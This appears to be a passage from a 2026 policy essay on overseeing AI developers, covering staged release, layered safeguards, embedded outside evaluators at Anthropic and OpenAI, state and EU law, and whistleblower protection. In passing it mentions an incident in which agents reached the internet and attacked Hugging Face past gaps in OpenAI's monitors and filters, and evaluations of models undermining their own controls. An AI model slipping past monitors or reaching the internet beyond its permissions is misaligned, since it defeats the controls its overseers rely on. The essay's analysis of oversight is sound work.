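Error budgets do not work for rare disasters. Suppose that one task in 10 million leads to a $4 million fraud. At 200,000 tasks a month, this will happen about once every four years. The monthly count would be zero for years, and then one failure would use 5% of a budget that counts it the same as a wrongly deleted email. The firm could give larger losses more weight, but the count would still be zero until the fraud. For such risks, the firm has to reduce the size of the worst loss, with a payment cap or narrower permissions, and treat near misses as seriously as losses.

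David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October, objects to learning by release on similar grounds. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that AI's abilities are advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to make it act on human goals. Bot Mutiny quotes his complaint that the industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "are coarse". If he is right, a company that releases a model in stages may not recognise the warning signs.

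OpenAI replies that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so testing has to be combined with limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause. The rule of three supports this, since nobody can run enough tests to prove that a serious failure is rare enough. In a 2025 post, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company had argued more ambitiously that AI improves continuously, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The post contrasted this with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, a language model the company held back in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI in fact released GPT-2 in stages over that year, from the smallest version to the largest, so it was cautious and learned from release at the same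 time.

How much review can wait until after release depends mostly on how bad an agent's first failure could be. With a $1,000 cap, the invoice agent's first fraud would be a small loss that reviewers could learn from, and holding the agent back until it was perfect would needlessly leave customers paying invoices by hand. But a model that can break into well-protected systems might do its worst damage the first time. Staged release limits how many people use such a model, but not the harm it can do to people who don't use it.

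For models like that, Robinson's preference for several layers of protection is better, as long as the layers don't fail together. Three independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will all fail together one time in a million, but if one mistake can disable all three, the chance is closer to one in 100. Nuclear plants and airports are also monitored while they operate, so his approach still needs review after release, but it requires more evidence before release. OpenAI had more than one layer in September, but the network filter had a gap and the automatic stop did not work, which left only the alert and the people who answered it.

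## Who checks the reviewers?

OpenAI wrote the safety case that failed in September, ran the monitors, investigated the failure and decided when training could restart. Its staff may have done this honestly, but they were checking their own employer. Every company that reviews its own products is in effect promising to police itself, and research on American factories gives some idea of when companies keep that promise.

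### Factories that promised to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Companies that accept the offer also promise to prevent further violations, which is easy to say. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out which ones kept that promise.

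Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment to regulate themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. A plant manager who promises reform to end a threat has less reason to follow through once the threat is gone. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed self-regulation to work, were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

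A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had, on average, fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The improvement was clear among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of it among the others. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the self-policing facilities. That makes sense for a plant with a clean record, but it weakens the surveillance that made promises more reliable.

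Both studies are observational, since facilities chose whether to make a commitment and regulators chose which facilities to watch. Large plants probably attract more inspectors and also employ more environmental staff, which could explain part of the link between surveillance and kept commitments. It is harder to see how plant size would explain the result on threats.

Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, summarises the research as showing that firms respond more to being watched than to being threatened. Short told her that activists can do some of the watching, as "another set of eyeballs". Legal sanctions still matter, and Ruvinsky quotes a commentator named Salzman, who says there is plenty of data that "big sticks lead to better compliance".

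AI companies look like poor candidates by these standards. They made their main promises of 2026 after serious incidents, while politicians were discussing new rules. No American law provides for inspections of AI laboratories as the Clean Air Act does for factories. Inspectors can also measure a factory's emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would work against its developer.

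### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the attack, and a tester with only the finished model could not have discovered that.

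In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot release everything relevant to its safety work, because some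 of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

Three weeks later METR published its first results under deep access, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that people lose control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

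*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The numbers barely differ, but readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was. Only someone who had read both versions could point this out, and Anthropic allowed METR to do so.

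Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed. It also reported that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so another expert might have read it differently, and outside experts cannot check METR's reading.

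Before the access began, SE Gyges (2026) said flatly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

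METR's willingness to dispute Anthropic's public wording is some evidence that its reviewers are not too friendly with the company, but METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. A bank cannot dismiss a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change. If METR thought a training run should stop, it could only tell Anthropic and then, subject to redactions, the public.

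### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have agreed only in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, and will publish some of what it learns. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.

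| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs its confirmation to use employees' remarks that it cannot establish independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that only staff use |

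Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he says the programme does not meet Altman's September promise. OpenAI says it fulfils a different commitment, the White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the company may be retreating from the stronger promise.

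Other critics focus on assessors' access to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees are the people who tell outside assessors what the assessors have missed.

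OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and ask the company to confirm what they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is reasonable for a first attempt, and a company with secrets worth billions has reason to control who talks about them. But the critics are right that the restriction can make faults harder to find. Suppose one of a company's 20 research projects has a serious fault, and an assessor may examine two projects. If she picks at random, she has a 10% chance of examining the faulty one. If she can read what engineers write to one another, she can pick the two projects they are worried about. If the company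 picks, her chance may be lower than 10%, even if nobody means to mislead her, because managers tend to offer the work they understand best. Before the Hugging Face attack, only staff on a few teams knew that agents were getting onto the internet. An assessor assigned to a different model's training run would probably not have met them.

Some of OpenAI's terms are better than they first appear. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can judge the limits on its access. Its unredacted report goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which gives the directors a source of information besides management. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI declined to confirm an employee's account.

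### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework. It must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, and handles risks from its own use of a model, and what internal governance ensures that this happens. The act does not specify the form of that governance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

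The European Union's code of practice is more specific. Companies that sign it agree to assign responsibility for risk at every level, from the board down, and to give the people responsible enough money, staff and access to do the job. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both regimes. The company can be punished under the law for breaking the framework's rules, but it wrote most of them itself. This resembles the start of the process Edelman found in employment law, where employers designed the procedures that courts later accepted as compliance. Lawmakers had little choice but to let companies write the rules, since regulators in 2025 knew less about testing frontier models than the companies did. Whether AI law follows the same course depends on whether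 a regulator or court asks if a framework works.

Both regimes regulate the model but mostly not the product. OpenAI's framework covers models OpenAI has released, but it covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", where the danger comes from a model getting around oversight. Tools matter if they raise a model's abilities. For example, the top cyber tier includes a "tool-augmented model" that can attack well-defended systems without help. But the framework concerns catastrophes, so it would not cover an agent that pays a few hundred false invoices.

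The company that makes the invoice agent would probably have no obligations under either regime, because it buys its model from someone else. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for products in certain high-risk uses, including screening job applicants, but paying bills is not one of them. Ordinary law on payments and negligence applies, mainly after a customer has lost money. A reviewer who wants the payment cap cannot cite a frontier AI statute that requires it. Meta's reviewers have more support because they can cite the FTC's order.

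A threshold based on computing power also has a weakness, because a developer that finds a way to train an equally capable model with less computation can fall below it.

### Staff who speak up

Employees know things that assessors and regulators do not, and some of them will report a danger if they can do so without losing their jobs. California's act forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities create a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors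 every quarter. The European code asks companies not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

These protections cover only certain people reporting certain dangers to certain recipients. They don't cover a security reviewer at the invoice company who complains that the agent can edit bank details. General employment law may protect her if she reports something she reasonably believes is illegal, but a bad design usually isn't illegal.

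Who receives the information may matter more. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) that an investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

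*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) describes the account the researchers gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter warned that the dismissals and the company's statements about them had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

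OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but it gave no more specific reason.

Neither side has published what the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule because he thinks the assessor needs the information, and a company can enforce that rule sincerely while its other staff learn to tell assessors as little as possible. Whatever OpenAI's motives, an engineer who saw three safety researchers lose their jobs will probably hesitate to volunteer anything to METR, even things she is allowed to say.

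California's act might not protect employees who give documents to an outside evaluator such as METR, even one the company invited in, because its protection depends on who receives the information and outside evaluators are not on the list. An employee who took the same documents to the attorney general would have a much stronger case. Lawmakers could add accredited assessors to the list. Companies would object that this lets any employee decide which secrets to disclose, which would be a fair objection unless the law also bound the assessors to secrecy.

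OpenAI's November terms at least make the boundary clearer, because employees know that the company has agreed only to conversations with those on Apollo's approved list. But the people left off the list may include those with the most worrying things to say. OpenAI could reduce the harm by giving staff a short written description of what anyone may tell an assessor without asking first, such as the existence of an incident, its date and the team that handled it. An assessor could then request the details through the formal route.

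### How outside checks can become ceremonial

Outside assessors give a company legitimacy, which Meyer and Rowan thought organisations wanted from their formal procedures. A company could get most of that benefit just by announcing the assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these assessments "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo has an interest in saying this because it wants the access, but it would also lose if companies took the advice seriously and published a record of findings they had ignored.

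The risk exists even when everyone acts in good faith. Assessors need the company's permission to return, and the few organisations with the right skills work for several of the companies at once. METR, for example, now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, believing it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but the episode also shows how close an assessor can come to the company it assesses.

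A narrow scope can produce false reassurance even when the assessors do excellent work. Transluce might find that OpenAI's tests for deception are sound, and a newspaper might then report that outsiders had found OpenAI's models safe. Transluce would not have made that claim, and it could not discuss the unreleased models, which have caused most of the trouble. Rae and Alexander described the same effect in safety work.

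Regulators could make the same mistake. American environmental officials relaxed their scrutiny of factories that had promised to police themselves, which was justified only for factories with good records. If California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office asked Anthropic fewer questions because six METR staff were there, the assessors would have replaced some of the pressure that keeps companies honest when they regulate themselves. The assessors would do more good by giving regulators questions to ask. When METR reports that a company crossed its own warning threshold earlier than the company said, an official with legal powers can demand the evidence that the company removed from the public version.

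METR's assessment led it to disagree publicly with the company that had given it access, which a purely ceremonial scheme would not have produced. Nobody outside the companies yet knows of a launch or training run that an embedded assessor changed. OpenAI's pilots are too new to have shown such an effect. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the terms. If OpenAI then grants the access that Transluce reports it was refused this winter, the company's claim that it is building up gradually will look much stronger.
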